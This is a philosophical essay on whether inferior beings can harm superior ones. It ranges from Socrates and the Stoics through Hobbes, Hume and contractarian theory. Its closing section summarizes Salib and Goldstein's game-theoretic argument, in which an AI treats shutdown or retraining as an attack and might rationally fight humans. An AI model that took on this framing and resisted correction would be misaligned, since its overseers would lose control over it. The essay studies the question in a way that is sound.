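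Defining the superior as the virtuous is not enough either. If harm includes pain and death, the trial and execution of Socrates is a counterexample. The principle could be true only if harm also means the loss of virtue. It would then mean that nobody can take away another person's good character, which is an interesting claim about character but does not settle whether good people need protection from others.

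This idea of harm has an odd consequence for what others owe the virtuous. Seneca points out that if nobody can injure the wise man, nobody can do him a service either, because he lacks nothing that anyone could give him. He can benefit from his own choices, but other people can't make him better or worse off, just as the schoolboy in Singer's example can't make a stone better or worse off by kicking it.

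Seneca still thinks it is wrong to attack the wise man. He says that an attacker is guilty as soon as he tries, and that people inclined to attack benefit from refraining. But this protects the wise man for the sake of his attackers, much as Kant would protect a dog for the sake of other people. Most of us would think the mob should have left Cato alone for Cato's own sake.

### Torture

Aristotle, who studied under Plato, denied that virtue is enough for happiness, by which he meant a life that goes well as a whole. He considered virtue the most important part of happiness, but thought happiness also requires external goods, meaning things outside a person's character that luck can give or take away. Some, such as money and friends, are tools for acting well, since nobody can be generous with nothing to give. Lacking others, such as good children, spoils a life directly. Aristotle's example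 was Priam, the king of Troy, who prospered until old age and then lost his sons and his city.

Aristotle partly agreed with Socrates. He thought such misfortunes would not make a good man wretched, because a good man would bear them nobly and never do anything hateful. But he also thought that nobody would call Priam happy, and he said that people who call a good man happy while he is being broken on the wheel are talking nonsense.

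Seneca discusses a similar case in another essay, *On Providence*. According to Roman tradition, the Carthaginians tortured the general Regulus to death after he kept his word to return to them. Seneca describes the nails in his skin and his endless sleeplessness, and claims that if Regulus were made whole again, he would still give the senate the same advice. That may be true, but it would show only that torture had not changed his values, not that it had left him unharmed. A woman who runs into a burning house to save a child may be glad she did it and still wish she had no burns.

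The Stoics could accept that Regulus felt pain, since Seneca says that a brave man feels adversity and overcomes it. But some victims of torture give way and betray their friends. In *Of courage*, a tyrant boasts that he will conquer a man's principles by terror, and Epictetus replies that a will that gives in has conquered itself. This reply is harsh toward someone who held out for three weeks. It also does not show that the torturer had no part in the betrayal, since the victim would not have betrayed anyone if the torturer had left him alone.

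A Stoic could answer that the victim was never wise. But if giving way proves that a person was not wise, no example can count against the claim that the wise never give way. Seneca also admits that a wise man may appear only once in many ages. If the wise are that rare, the principle does not cover the many decent people who fall short of wisdom.

### Brain injury

Unlike torture, a blow to the head leaves no room to argue about whether the victim consented. A robber might hit a patient and honest woman with an iron bar, causing brain damage that leaves her violent and unable to keep a promise. She would then be worse in the excellence that Socrates regarded as proper to human beings, so the robber would have harmed her even by the definition in the *Republic*.

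Even if the woman has become ill rather than unjust, because she can no longer control what she does, she has still been harmed by Socrates' definition. He defined harm as becoming worse in human excellence, and a person can lose an excellence without acquiring the opposite vice. Similarly, a horse that someone has lamed is a worse horse, though it has done nothing wrong. Death may be different from the woman's case, because she is still alive, whereas if death is the end of a person, there is nobody left to be worse.

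In *On Firmness*, Seneca imagines Serenus raising a version of this problem by complaining that the Stoics deny that a wise man can be mad but admit that he can lose his reason and babble. Seneca insists that he is not just playing with words, but he does not explain how a man who has lost his reason can keep a virtue that depends on it.

The Stoics disagreed about whether virtue can be lost. According to the ancient biographer Diogenes Laertius, Chrysippus thought that drunkenness or melancholy, which then included some kinds of madness, could destroy a person's virtue, while Cleanthes thought that nothing could. If Chrysippus was right, a bad man might take away a wise man's virtue by forcing wine on him, and the order principle is false even on its own terms. Cleanthes could save the principle, but he would have to say that a man who babbles and attacks his friends may still be perfectly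 wise, which would make wisdom unrelated to how he thinks or behaves.

Augustine held that no physical object can overthrow a virtuous mind, because minds are better and more powerful than bodies. He might say that the woman's mind is intact and that her damaged brain only prevents it from showing. Nobody could disprove this by watching her. But she can no longer use her judgement to guide her life, and it would be strange to say that the robber left everything of value untouched.

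### Bereavement

Losing a child need not make a parent less virtuous, so it is a better test of whether losing virtue is the only harm. Seneca tells the story of the philosopher Stilbo, whose city fell to King Demetrius. Soldiers plundered his estate and raped his daughters. When the king asked Stilbo whether he had lost anything, he answered that he still had everything that was his. Seneca admires this reply and says Stilbo was unharmed.

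Epictetus gives similar advice in *The Handbook*. If your child dies, he says, you should think that you have given the child back, even if a bad man took what you had. You should treat whatever you have as travellers treat an inn. This may console some people, especially those who believe that a god lent them their children. But if a thief steals a library book, the borrower can no longer read it, even though she never owned it, and the thief was not collecting it for the library.

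Augustine offers a more general explanation of why such losses hurt. He lists the goods that others can take from us against our will, among them health, freedom, family and property. He says that losing them is no penalty to anyone who does not love them, and that a person who uses them rightly is ready to lose them. This is good advice about money, but applied to children it seems to make the parents' love part of the problem. Most people would think less of a father who did not mind what happened to his daughters. Caring about them involves treating them well, but it also means that his own life goes worse when theirs do.

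Whether or not the soldiers harmed Stilbo, they harmed his daughters. Seneca mentions the daughters only as something their father might have lost, and does not ask what the attack did to them. If harm were only loss of virtue, the soldiers would not have harmed the daughters either, since being raped does not make a woman less just.

The Stoics replied to Aristotle that a wise man would prefer to have health and living children, though they are not strictly good. He has reason to choose them, but he can lose them without losing anything good. The imaginary Serenus has already answered this by complaining that the Stoics deny that a wise man is ever a slave, then admit that someone may sell him and that he will have to obey, so that "only the names of things are changed".

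A wise father would presumably stop a murderer from killing his child if he could. If he has a reason to do that, a neighbour who hears the child scream has a reason to help him. She does not need to know whether he would call the death a harm.

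## What follows if inferior beings can harm superior ones

If harm includes pain and death, as it does outside the arguments of Socrates and the Stoics, inferior beings harm superior ones all the time. The American pathologist Howard Ricketts died in 1910 of typhus, the disease he was studying, so a bacterium that cannot think at all killed a scientist. A thug can kill a saint for her purse. These deaths are a problem for the order principle, because the following claims cannot all be true:

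1. In a well-ordered world, the inferior cannot harm the superior.
2. The inferior sometimes do harm the superior.
3. The world is well ordered.

Plato, Augustine and Thomas Aquinas did not state the problem in this form, but their works suggest ways to resolve it. One can say that the world is disordered, that whoever prevailed was not really inferior, or that the principle is false.

### A world in revolt

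Christian theologians blamed the disorder of a well-made world on human disobedience. In Book XIV of *The City of God*, Augustine describes a Paradise in which the animals were harmless and subject to the first man and woman. God gave the couple one command, which was easy to keep, and they broke it. As a fitting punishment for refusing to obey the being above them, they lost the obedience of what was below them. Augustine was thinking mainly of our flesh, which he wrote "now torments us by insubordination", since the body falls ill, ages and dies whether or not the person wants it to.

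Thomas Aquinas applied the idea to other species in *Whether Adam in the state of innocence had mastership over the animals*, part of his thirteenth-century *Summa Theologiae*. He held that nothing naturally subject to humans disobeyed them until they disobeyed God. In *Of Things Pertaining To The First Man's Will*, also in the *Summa*, he explains that the soul controlled the body through God's grace, and that humans lost this control when they lost grace. Seneca argued that virtue is safe because of its own strength, whereas Aquinas thought humans could control lower beings only while they obeyed God.

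Aquinas gave three reasons why animals are naturally subject to humans. First, the less perfect exists for the use of the more perfect, as plants use the earth, animals use plants, and humans use plants and animals. Second, God governs lower things through higher ones. Third, animals have only instincts suited to particular tasks, while humans can reason about any practical matter. At best, these are reasons why humans should rule animals. Animals could still harm the humans who rule them, as bees can sting the beekeeper who uses them.

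Aquinas also did not think that a well-ordered world would be peaceful. He held that lions and falcons ate other animals even before the first sin, because human sin did not change their nature. He called it unreasonable to believe, as some did, that fierce animals had then been tame towards one another.

It is also unclear how disordered these theologians thought the world had become, because they regarded the revolt as a just punishment. In Book XII of *The City of God*, reprinted as *Augustine on the Origin of Moral Evil*, Augustine says that whatever is just is good, and he mentions the swarms of animals that God sent to punish the pride of the Egyptians. If a well-ordered world can include such punishments, the inferior can harm the superior there. A defender of the order principle would have to narrow it to say that the inferior cannot harm innocent superiors.

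The death of a baby from malaria seems to refute even this narrower principle. Augustine would reply that the first sin corrupted human nature and that every descendant of Adam and Eve inherits the corruption. Anyone who doubts that a baby can deserve malaria needs another explanation. There is also no evidence of a time when animals were harmless to people. Fossils suggest that leopards hunted early relatives of humans more than a million years ago.

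Augustine thought that only God was wholly safe from injury. He says in Book XII that people who oppose God hurt only themselves, and adds in Book XIV that human disobedience did not punish God, who does not need our service the way we need our body's service. His explanation suggests that safety depends less on rank than on having no needs. A cook can poison a general who outranks him, because the general has to eat.

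### Callicles and the strength of the many

Someone who wants to keep both the order principle and the belief that the world is well ordered could say that whoever prevails was never inferior. This idea comes from an imagined argument in Plato's *Gorgias* between Socrates and Callicles, an ambitious Athenian.

Callicles claims that by nature it is right for the better to have more than the worse, and the stronger more than the weaker. He thinks animals and conquering states show this. In his view, the weak majority make laws requiring equality to stop anyone stronger from getting more than they have. They tame the best and strongest people from childhood, like young lions, by teaching them that equal shares are just. Occasionally a man with enough force breaks free and tramples on the laws.

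Callicles complains that inferior people have harmed superior ones, and he blames convention for overturning the order of nature. Socrates gets him to agree that "better", "superior" and "stronger" mean the same thing. The many are stronger than any one man, since they make the laws that restrain him. So the many are superior, and by Callicles' standard their laws are right by nature. But the many believe that equal shares are just and that doing wrong is more shameful than suffering it, so the equality that Callicles called a mere convention is also right by nature.

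Callicles protests that by "superior" he meant wiser people, not a pack of slaves with strong bodies. Socrates asks whether a doctor, who knows most about food, should then get the largest ration, and whether the best weaver should have the biggest coat. Callicles now says he means people who are wise about public affairs and brave enough to carry out their plans. Socrates complains that Callicles never says the same thing twice about the same subject.

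None of these definitions saves the order principle in a useful form. If the superior are those who prevail, no inferior ever harms a superior, but only by definition. On this view, the bacterium was superior to Ricketts, and a thug who kills a saint is superior to her. Nobody has any reason to admire or obey superiors of this kind. If the superior are the wise and brave, the principle is more than a matter of definition, but Callicles has just described how a crowd of their inferiors tames them.

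Callicles supplies other counterexamples. He warns Socrates that the most worthless accuser could have him put to death, because philosophy has not taught him how to defend himself in court. Plato's readers knew that this had happened. Callicles' examples of the strong following nature are the Persian king Xerxes, who invaded Greece, and Xerxes' father, who invaded Scythia, both of whom failed.

### More capacities, more ways to suffer harm

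The remaining possibility is that the order principle is false. Besides the many examples, a good reason to think so is that beings with greater capacities can suffer more kinds of harm.

Augustine provides much of the argument in Book XII, although he was trying to show that wicked angels have a noble nature despite their misery. He says nothing can injure a being that has no good to lose. Eyes can go blind, but nobody ranks them below parts of the body that cannot. Likewise, he ranks even a being in pain above a stone, which cannot feel, and even a wretched rational being above things that cannot be miserable.

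The argument against the order principle takes his remarks further than he did:

1. A being with greater capacities can have more kinds of good in its life.
2. Others harm a being when they deprive it of something good or spoil its enjoyment of it.
3. So a being with greater capacities can suffer more kinds of harm.
4. Destroying something good often takes far less ability than having or making it.
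5. So a being with lesser capacities will often be able to harm one with greater capacities.

A mouse can suffer pain and fear, while a human can also suffer humiliation, the death of a friend or the loss of her life's work. Someone who cannot read can burn the only copy of a novel that took its author ten years to write.

Kindness also makes people more vulnerable to harm. Someone who cares about many others has more to grieve over, and a trusting person is easier to cheat. People could avoid these harms by caring about nothing, but when Socrates mentions the belief that people who want nothing are happy, Callicles replies that stones and corpses would then be extremely happy.

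The order principle says that the inferior *cannot* harm the superior, but intelligence at most makes such harm less likely. Greater capacities create more ways to harm a being, but they also help it protect itself. Mice cannot make vaccines, while human medicine now prevents or cures many infections that used to kill people. A mind far cleverer than ours might foresee nearly every attack. So a more capable being may suffer less harm overall.

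### Cleverer, kinder or one of us

If the order principle were true, however, who would be safe would depend on whether "superior" means cleverer, kinder or one of us. The table applies each meaning to four cases, taking "us" to be humankind, and compares the results with an ordinary rule that nobody may harm another unjustly. None of the philosophers discussed above makes this comparison.

| | Superior means cleverer | Superior means kinder | Superior means human | Rule against unjust harm |
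|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bacterium kills a kind scientist | Impossible | Impossible, if bacteria count as less kind | Impossible | Does not apply, since bacteria cannot follow rules |
| A stupid thug kills a clever saint | Impossible | Impossible | Possible | Forbidden |
| A cruel genius kills a kind man of modest intellect | Possible | Impossible | Possible | Forbidden |
| A farmer torments a pig for fun | Possible | Unclear, since it is hard to judge the pig's conduct | Possible | Forbidden, if pigs have moral standing |

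If inferior beings could not harm superior ones, and intelligence made a being superior, the most intelligent being would be safe from everyone and able to harm everyone else. If being human were what made a being superior, wolves could not bite people, though people could still shoot wolves. Murder would be as common as before, because the murderer and the victim would both belong to the superior group.

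The world in which the superior are the kinder looks more attractive, because very kind people seldom want to hurt anyone. But their kindness already protects the people below them, so the order principle adds nothing. Where nobody is very kind, the principle has the strange result that the slightly less cruel of two gangsters could shoot the other, who could not shoot back.

Augustine closed this gap in his early dialogue by counting anything superior to a virtuous mind as just. A ranking that leaves out justice does not protect the inferior in this way, as his own story of Paradise illustrates. The animals there could not hurt anyone, but a proud angel, by nature higher than humans according to Aquinas, used what Augustine calls the "superior force of his angelic nature" to speak through the serpent and deceive the woman.

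A rule against unjust harm protects the pig from the farmer and the farmer from other people, without anyone having to rank them. Breaking the rule does not refute it, just as a murder does not refute the claim that murder is wrong. By contrast, a single death from typhus refutes the claim that bacteria cannot kill scientists. The rule does not protect anyone from typhus, which is a problem for medicine. It also needs an account of which harms are unjust, since surgeons and people who fight off attackers cause harm too.

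### Whether the lower may harm the higher in defence

Someone can admit that inferiors are able to harm their superiors and still insist that they are not permitted to. In AD 61 a slave murdered the Roman official Pedanius Secundus, and the authorities executed all of the roughly four hundred slaves in his household. They plainly knew that a slave could kill his master, and the law they enforced was meant to deter slaves from doing so.

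Few people now think that rank protects anyone in that way. But if moral status comes in degrees, it is unclear what someone may do to an attacker of higher status than the victim. Kagan devotes a chapter of *How to Count Animals, More or Less* to this problem. According to Jeff Sebo's (2021) review of the book, Kagan discusses defending animals against people, people against animals, and animals against other animals. Kagan concludes that animals and people all have a right to defence, but that the strength of this right depends on the being's status and perhaps its innocence.

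Kagan explains the difference in strength by saying that rights rest on autonomy, roughly the ability to direct one's own life, which animals have to a lesser degree. Elmore (2022), in *Review of How to Count Animals, more or less*, illustrates the difference with Kagan's example of a castaway who must kill a deer to survive. If the deer's right to life were as strong as a person's, the castaway would have to starve. Kagan thinks he may kill the deer. Eliot Michaelson, in another review, *How to Count Animals More or Less*, points out that the deer would probably lose far more time alive than the man would gain from its meat, and that Kagan's answer rests on common sense. Michaelson adds that until quite recently, common sense held that animals do not count at all. The deer is not attacking anyone, so the example is about the strength of its rights, not about defence.

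A formula can show how status might affect defence, though this one and its numbers are invented for illustration and are not Kagan's. Suppose a defender may harm an attacker as long as the harm, multiplied by the attacker's status, is no more than ten times the harm prevented, multiplied by the victim's status. A man with a status of 1 is about to cause 50 units of pain to a dog with a status of 0.1. The weighted harm to the dog is 5, so a passer-by may cause the man up to ten times that, or 50 units of harm, to stop him. If the victim were a woman with a status of 1, the limit would be 500. The dog therefore has a weaker claim to defence than the woman, but the man's higher status does not make him immune to harm in the dog's defence.

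Whether a passer-by may kill a person to save an animal is much more controversial. *Hunting, the Duty to Aid, and Wild Animal Ethics* considers Kagan's arguments and reports the intuition that nobody may kill even a hunter who shoots animals for sport, but admits that this is hard to explain. It suggests that a principle from the American philosopher Tom Regan may help explain it. Regan held that when innocent beings will suffer whatever one does, one should spare whichever would end up worst off. He thought that death is a greater loss for a human than for a dog, so the principle favours the human. But Regan was writing about conflicts between innocent beings, and he thought that a man who kills animals for sport violates their rights.

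This problem is harder for people who give animals the same moral status as humans. *Animal rights and self-defense theory* examines a related dispute about abortion. Judith Jarvis Thomson had argued that a woman may end a pregnancy in self-defence even if the foetus has full moral status. McMahan replied that a foetus with full status would also have a claim to be defended by other people. If a pig had that status, it seems that anyone could use force against a slaughterman, just as they could against a murderer. One answer is that defensive force must protect the victim, and attacking one slaughterman would save few pigs because someone else would soon replace him. This answer is less helpful when a lone hunter is aiming at a wolf, since stopping him could save the wolf.

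An attacking animal, unlike most human attackers, is not to blame for what it does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Self-Defense* describes two accounts of when someone becomes liable to defensive harm, meaning that harming them in defence would not wrong them. On one account, only people who are to blame for a threat are liable. This seems too strict, because it would exclude someone who, through no fault of his own, is falling towards a victim and will crush her. On Thomson's account, he is liable even though he is blameless, because he will otherwise violate the victim's right not to be harmed. A wolf that attacks a hiker is also blameless. Thomson's account might explain why the hiker may kill it, but only if an animal can violate a right without knowing what rights are.

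How the danger arose also matters. Abbate (2015), in *The Search for Liability in the Defensive Killing of Nonhuman Animals*, objects that theories of animal rights seem to let people harm any threatening animal without question, and asks who is liable when humans created the threat. Suppose a tourist picks up a bear cub for a photograph and its mother charges. He has a weaker case for shooting her than a sleeping camper has for shooting a bear that attacks him, although the two men have the same status and so do the two bears.

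A graded theory is most troubling when the attacker ranks above humans. Suppose a superhuman being with a status of 20 tries to kill a woman with a status of 1, and death would cost either of them 100 units. The weighted harm to her is 100, so the formula above lets her cause up to 1,000 units of weighted harm to save herself. Killing the attacker would cause 2,000. If nothing less would stop it, she would have to let it kill her. According to Sebo, Kagan accepts that superior beings would count for more than humans and finds this tolerable partly because they would still have strong duties to us. But the woman needs to defend herself precisely because the attacker is ignoring those duties.

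The formula probably goes wrong by giving the attacker's interests full weight during its own wrongful attack. The attacker, unlike the woman, can avoid all harm by stopping. If wrongdoers forfeit some of their protection, a superhuman wrongdoer should too. Its status could still be a reason for her to escape through a window, if she can, instead of killing it, though she would have a similar reason to spare a human attacker. On this view, she is permitted to kill the superhuman being if she has to, though she might not be able to.

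## The power to harm as a reason for equal protection

A right to fight back is of little use to someone who would lose, so several philosophers have tried to show that the ability to fight back gives the strong a reason to protect the weak. Since the order principle is false, the weak can harm the strong, and the strong may do better by reaching an agreement with them.

### Hobbes and the law against pride

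Thomas Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), admits that some people are stronger or quicker than others. But he thinks nobody can rely on such advantages, because "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest". A weak man can poison a strong one, or join with others who are in the same danger. The English philosopher builds on this over three chapters:

1. The weakest can kill the strongest, by stealth or by alliance.
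2. So people are roughly equal in ability and have equal hopes of getting what they want.
3. When two people want something they can't share, they become enemies. Each fears the other, and the safest course is often to attack first.
4. Without a government to keep them in check, people therefore live in a state of war and in constant fear of violent death.
5. Anyone who fears death and wants a comfortable life has a reason to seek peace.
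6. People who think themselves equal to others will make peace only on equal terms.
7. So anyone who wants peace should acknowledge the others as equals.

Hobbes calls the conclusion a law of nature, meaning a rule for staying alive that people can discover by reasoning, and he calls breaking it pride.

Hobbes thought that, leaving science aside, minds were even more equal than bodies. His evidence, offered partly as a joke, was that nearly everyone is content with his own share of wisdom, and that there is no better sign of equal shares. This is weak evidence, since most drivers also think they are better than average, but the argument doesn't need it. In chapter 15 he says that even if nature has made people unequal, those who think themselves equal will make peace only on equal terms, so the rest must grant them equality. A genius who wants peace therefore has to treat her neighbours as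 equals, whatever she privately thinks of them.

Hobbes was answering Aristotle, who had written that some people are by nature fit to command and others to serve. Hobbes remarked that by the first group Aristotle meant philosophers like himself. He argued that very few people are so foolish that they would rather let others govern them than govern themselves, and that men who think themselves wise seldom win when they fight men who distrust their own wisdom.

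Hobbes's next law forbids anyone making peace from keeping a right that they would not let everyone else keep. But the equality he had in mind is limited, because he expected people to use their equal position to set up a ruler with almost unlimited power, whose laws could then create lords and commoners.

### The price of an attack

An example with invented numbers shows how the danger of retaliation protects people. A baron would gain 10 units by seizing a peasant's field, but would lose 1,000 if she burned down his castle in revenge. If he cares only about himself, he will leave her alone when the chance of revenge is above 1%, because his expected loss is then more than 10 units.

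| Chance of revenge | Expected loss | Gain from the field | What the baron does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20 | 10 | Leaves her alone |
| 1% | 10 | 10 | Has no reason either way |
| 0.5% | 5 | 10 | Attacks |
| 0% | 0 | 10 | Attacks |

The break-even chance is the gain divided by the possible loss, which is 10 ÷ 1,000, or 1 percent. The peasant is equally clever, honest and easy to hurt in every row, and the calculation leaves out what losing the field does to her. She also loses her protection if she can do less damage. If she could do no worse than burn a barn worth 200, a 2 percent chance of revenge would cost the baron an expected 4 units, less than his gain of 10, and he would attack.

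Alliances can restore the protection. Suppose ten peasants, each with an independent 0.5 percent chance of burning the castle, agree to avenge one another. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 4.9 percent, so the baron's expected loss rises to about 49 units. The example also illustrates why Hobbes thought pride was dangerous to the proud. If the real chance of revenge is 2 percent but the baron trusts his walls and estimates the chance at 0.5 percent, he will attack and end up 10 units worse off on average.

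The power to harm can also provoke an attack. Suppose the baron thinks there is a 3 percent chance that the peasant will burn his castle even if he leaves her alone. He can end the danger by killing her, but there is a 2 percent chance that she will burn it first. If he leaves her alone, his expected loss is 30. If he kills her and takes the field, his expected loss is 20 and he gains 10 from the field, so he does better by killing her. Hobbes's solution was a government strong enough to punish them both, which would remove the reason to strike first.

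### Hume's defenceless creatures

Hobbes accepted that a being nobody can threaten may rule everyone else as it sees fit. He thought God had the right to rule because God's power is irresistible, and that a man with such power would have had the same right.

A century later, the Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *An Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), imagined creatures living among humans who could reason but were too weak in body and mind to resist us or make us feel their resentment, however badly we provoked them. Hume thought the laws of humanity would require us to treat them gently. But he thought we would owe them no justice, and they could own nothing, because they would have to give up whatever we wanted.

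The difference matters to the creatures. On Hume's view, a kind master who takes their house and gives them a warm barn may have been gentle enough, and he has violated no claim of theirs because they had no claim to the house. Like Seneca's advice to slave owners, this view leaves the master's power in place.

Hume reached this view because he thought that the rules of justice, especially those about property, exist only because they are useful. If everything people wanted were as plentiful as air, nobody would need property, and in a famine people may break open a granary without its owner's consent. He inferred that rules protecting the defenceless creatures would be useless too, but they would be useless only to the humans. The creatures would benefit greatly from having a house that nobody could take. Hume usually judged a rule by whether it benefits society as a whole, so his conclusion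 depends on leaving the creatures out of society. He left them out because he thought society requires some degree of equality, which here means equality of power.

He said that humans are plainly in this position towards animals, and that Europeans had been tempted to think they were in it towards American Indians, and so had thrown off the restraints of justice and even of humanity. He thought that men in many countries had reduced women to a similar slavery, but that women were usually able to break up the men's alliance and win a share of the same rights. These examples raise a problem for his theory. If the Europeans' only mistake was to overestimate their own superiority, then better weapons would have made their estimate correct, and the conquest would not have been unjust. Most people would say that it was unjust however little the victims could do to stop it.

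### Rough equality and mutual benefit

In *Laws and Morals*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart uses equality of power to help explain why all societies have certain rules. He assumes only that people generally want to survive, then lists five obvious facts: people are vulnerable to attack, they are roughly equal in power, their concern for others is limited, resources are scarce, and not everyone understands or sticks to their long-term interests. Given these facts, people need rules against violence and theft, rules for keeping promises, and some way to punish those who break the rules.

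In this explanation, the rule against killing has a point because people are vulnerable, and they have a reason to obey it because they are roughly equal. Hart points out that some animals have shells that make them almost immune to attack by their own kind, and that if humans became like them, one obvious reason for forbidding killing would vanish. Rough equality gives people a reason to obey because no one is powerful enough to dominate the others for long without help, and even the strongest man has to sleep. Hume's creatures are vulnerable but not roughly equal to humans. They need the rule as much as anyone, but nobody stronger has a selfish reason to follow it.

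Hart also describes what would happen if some people were vastly more powerful than the rest. Punishment would fail, because wrongdoers might be stronger than those who upheld the law. The weak would have to submit to the strong on the best terms they could get and live under their protection. Rival strong men might sometimes fight, though fear of defeat could keep an uneasy peace between them.

Individuals don't have to be giants for this to happen, since the strong can form alliances just as the weak can. Hart admits later in the chapter that a society can survive by protecting only some of its members, and that slave-owning societies have done so. Masters as a group had far more power than slaves as a group, even though any slave could kill his master.

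The Canadian philosopher David Gauthier put more weight on mutual benefit than on people's power to harm one another. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986) he argued that moral rules are the limits that rational people would agree to place on pursuing their own interests. Two farmers who help each other with the harvest both do better than they would alone, but each would do best by accepting help and not returning it. Gauthier argued that it is rational to become someone who keeps such bargains with others who keep theirs, because people can often tell who is trustworthy and they exclude cheats from later bargains.

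Gauthier thought a bargain could benefit both sides and still be unfair. He imagined masters who are tired of paying for guards and whips and offer to free their slaves if they will keep serving voluntarily. Everyone seems to gain, but once the slaves are free they have no reason to keep serving, since they agreed only to escape coercion. Gauthier concluded that people will keep a bargain only if it starts from a position that neither side has improved by making the other worse off.

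This takes away the baron's power to set terms by threatening the peasant, but only if he has something to gain from co-operating with her. Gauthier observed that humans benefit from horses without co-operating with them. A much stronger party may do best by coercing the weaker one, and he accepted that on his theory it would then have no reason to stop. He acknowledged that animals and people born with severe disabilities fall outside this kind of morality.

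### Those who can neither threaten nor trade

Allen Buchanan objected to this exclusion in a 1990 article. He contrasted justice as reciprocity, in which only contributors have claims, with what he called subject-centred justice, in which people have claims because of their needs or capacities, regardless of their ability to help or harm others.

Buchanan also pointed out that who can contribute depends on how a society organises its work. A man who cannot learn to read might be a full contributor in a farming village but unemployable in a city where most jobs are in offices. A society that moves from farms to offices partly decides who will be disabled, and it might do so unjustly. Someone who thinks that only contributors have claims cannot criticise the decision on behalf of those it excludes, because nobody knows who the contributors are until the society has decided.

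The British political philosopher Brian Barry called theories like Gauthier's "justice as mutual advantage". In *Theories of Justice* (1989) he argued that they fail to capture what people mean by justice, which is supposed to protect the weak from the strong. The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum, in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), traced the problem to a confusion between the people who make an agreement and the people it is for. Only those who can reason and bargain can draw up an agreement, but they could do so for the benefit of others as well. One of her examples is Eva Kittay's daughter Sesha, who is affectionate and loves music but cannot talk and needs help with almost everything. Nussbaum thinks the rules of Sesha's society should be for her too, even though she could not negotiate them.

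Contractarians, who derive moral rules from agreement, have several replies. One is that weakness is often temporary. An infant will grow up and may remember how others treated it, and any adult might become disabled, so self-interested people would want rules that protect infants and people who become disabled. This reply leaves out all animals and people who will never be able to threaten or trade. It also may not protect an infant from someone who intends to kill it.

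Another reply is that the weak have stronger people to defend them. The baron has to consider how a baby's mother would respond, and parents would not agree to rules that left their children unprotected. But an orphan may have nobody to bargain for her. This reply also justifies protecting the baby only for its mother's sake, so it doesn't show that the baby has moral standing.

In *The Animals Issue* (1992), Peter Carruthers defended a rule that gives standing to all humans and no animals. He argued that there is no sharp boundary between ordinary adults and humans who cannot reason, so people would be tempted to abuse any rule that drew one. Few people confuse humans with animals, so he thought a line between species was safer. This may be a good reason for a legal rule, but it implies that a severely disabled person has standing only because others might make mistakes or act in bad faith.

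Anita Silvers and Leslie Francis, in *Justice through Trust* (2005), suggested that people who form a society are building trust more than striking a bargain, and that someone who can't bargain can still take part in relationships of trust. People have more reason to trust a society that does not abandon its members when they become useless to it. This argument supports protecting Sesha, but it less clearly covers a pig, whose fate gives most people little reason to worry about their own.

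Rawls made a more radical change by asking what principles people would choose if they did not know their place in society or their own talents. Nobody could then use strength to get better terms. If people also did not know whether they would be severely disabled, or even a pig, they would presumably choose principles that protected severely disabled people and pigs, though Rawls himself did not go that far. This argument no longer relies on the power to harm. Rawls hid people's strength from them because he already believed that strength should not decide what they get.

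A contractarian can also accept the exclusion and agree with Hume that justice is only one part of morality. The peasant could then complain of injustice if someone stole her field, while Sesha would have to rely on kindness.

### Keeping the peace and counting

A shipping company may pay pirates to leave its crews alone. Its reason to pay grows stronger as the pirates get better guns, but the guns don't make the pirates' interests more important. The company would have just as good a reason to pay if its attackers were robots that felt and wanted nothing.

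The same is true of the baron. If a spy tells him that the peasant has died and her family has emigrated, he loses his reason to leave the field alone, and rightly so, since no one is left for him to wrong. But he also loses it if the spy tells him that she has broken both her arms. A reason based on her moral standing would not depend on what she can do to him.

Hobbes's law against pride requires more than leaving others alone. It also forbids openly calling them inferior, because contempt starts fights. But someone could obey this law by keeping his opinion to himself. Hobbes has shown why it is dangerous to treat others as inferior, which isn't evidence that they are equals.

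Keeping the peace might still lead people to care about one another. Salib and Goldstein, who write about AI, cite a study that found less religious violence today in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other. They also cite an experiment in which Israelis who got the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. These people may have come to value the other side, or they may only have had more to lose from a war.

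Power also affects whose claims people hear, though being able to enforce a claim doesn't make it better justified. Workers who can strike get meetings that other workers don't. The same effect helps explain why people so often ignore the interests of animals and infants.

### Humans and AI systems

The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein apply this kind of reasoning to advanced AI. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026, first released in 2024), they argue that the law should let some AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages, because this would make humans safer. They say their argument does not depend on whether the systems are conscious or have any moral standing.

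They have in mind systems that can plan strategically, have goals that conflict with ours, and are moderately powerful. Humans can simply control a weaker system, and a much stronger one could reliably overpower humanity. In between, each side could hurt the other but might lose a fight. At present the law treats AI systems as property. A company may switch off or retrain one whose goals it dislikes, which from the system's point of view is as bad as an attack, because it could no longer pursue those goals. Salib and Goldstein represent the situation with illustrative payoffs:

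| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | Humans 1,000, AI 1,000 | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| Humans leave AI alone | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | Humans 3,000, AI 3,000 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. If the AI attacks, humans get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If it doesn't, they get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. The AI faces the same choice, so both attack and end up with 1,000, though each would have got 3,000 if neither had attacked.

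Salib and Goldstein think that any peace secured by a ban on deleting AI systems would be fragile. Under such a ban, humans could make an AI work for them while treating it well enough that it preferred obedience to war, say with payoffs of 3,500 for humans and 1,500 for the AI. But suppose that attacking an unresisting opponent yields only 3,999. Humans would have to give the AI more than 1,000 of that to keep it from fighting, which would leave them with less than the 3,000 they could get by ignoring it. The AI might also doubt that humans would keep a promise that costs them money. And if humans expected the AI to grow stronger, they would have a reason to attack early, like the baron who fears that the peasant will strike first.

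Trade changes the incentives because both sides gain from it. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing power to use as it likes. If each exchange is worth 3 units to each side, then each side gains 5,001 units after 1,667 exchanges, more than it could have won by attacking. Salib and Goldstein add that an AI with property has something to lose, so courts could deter it with fines. They would not give AI systems a right to copy themselves freely, since an AI that could co-ordinate with millions of copies might no longer need peace.

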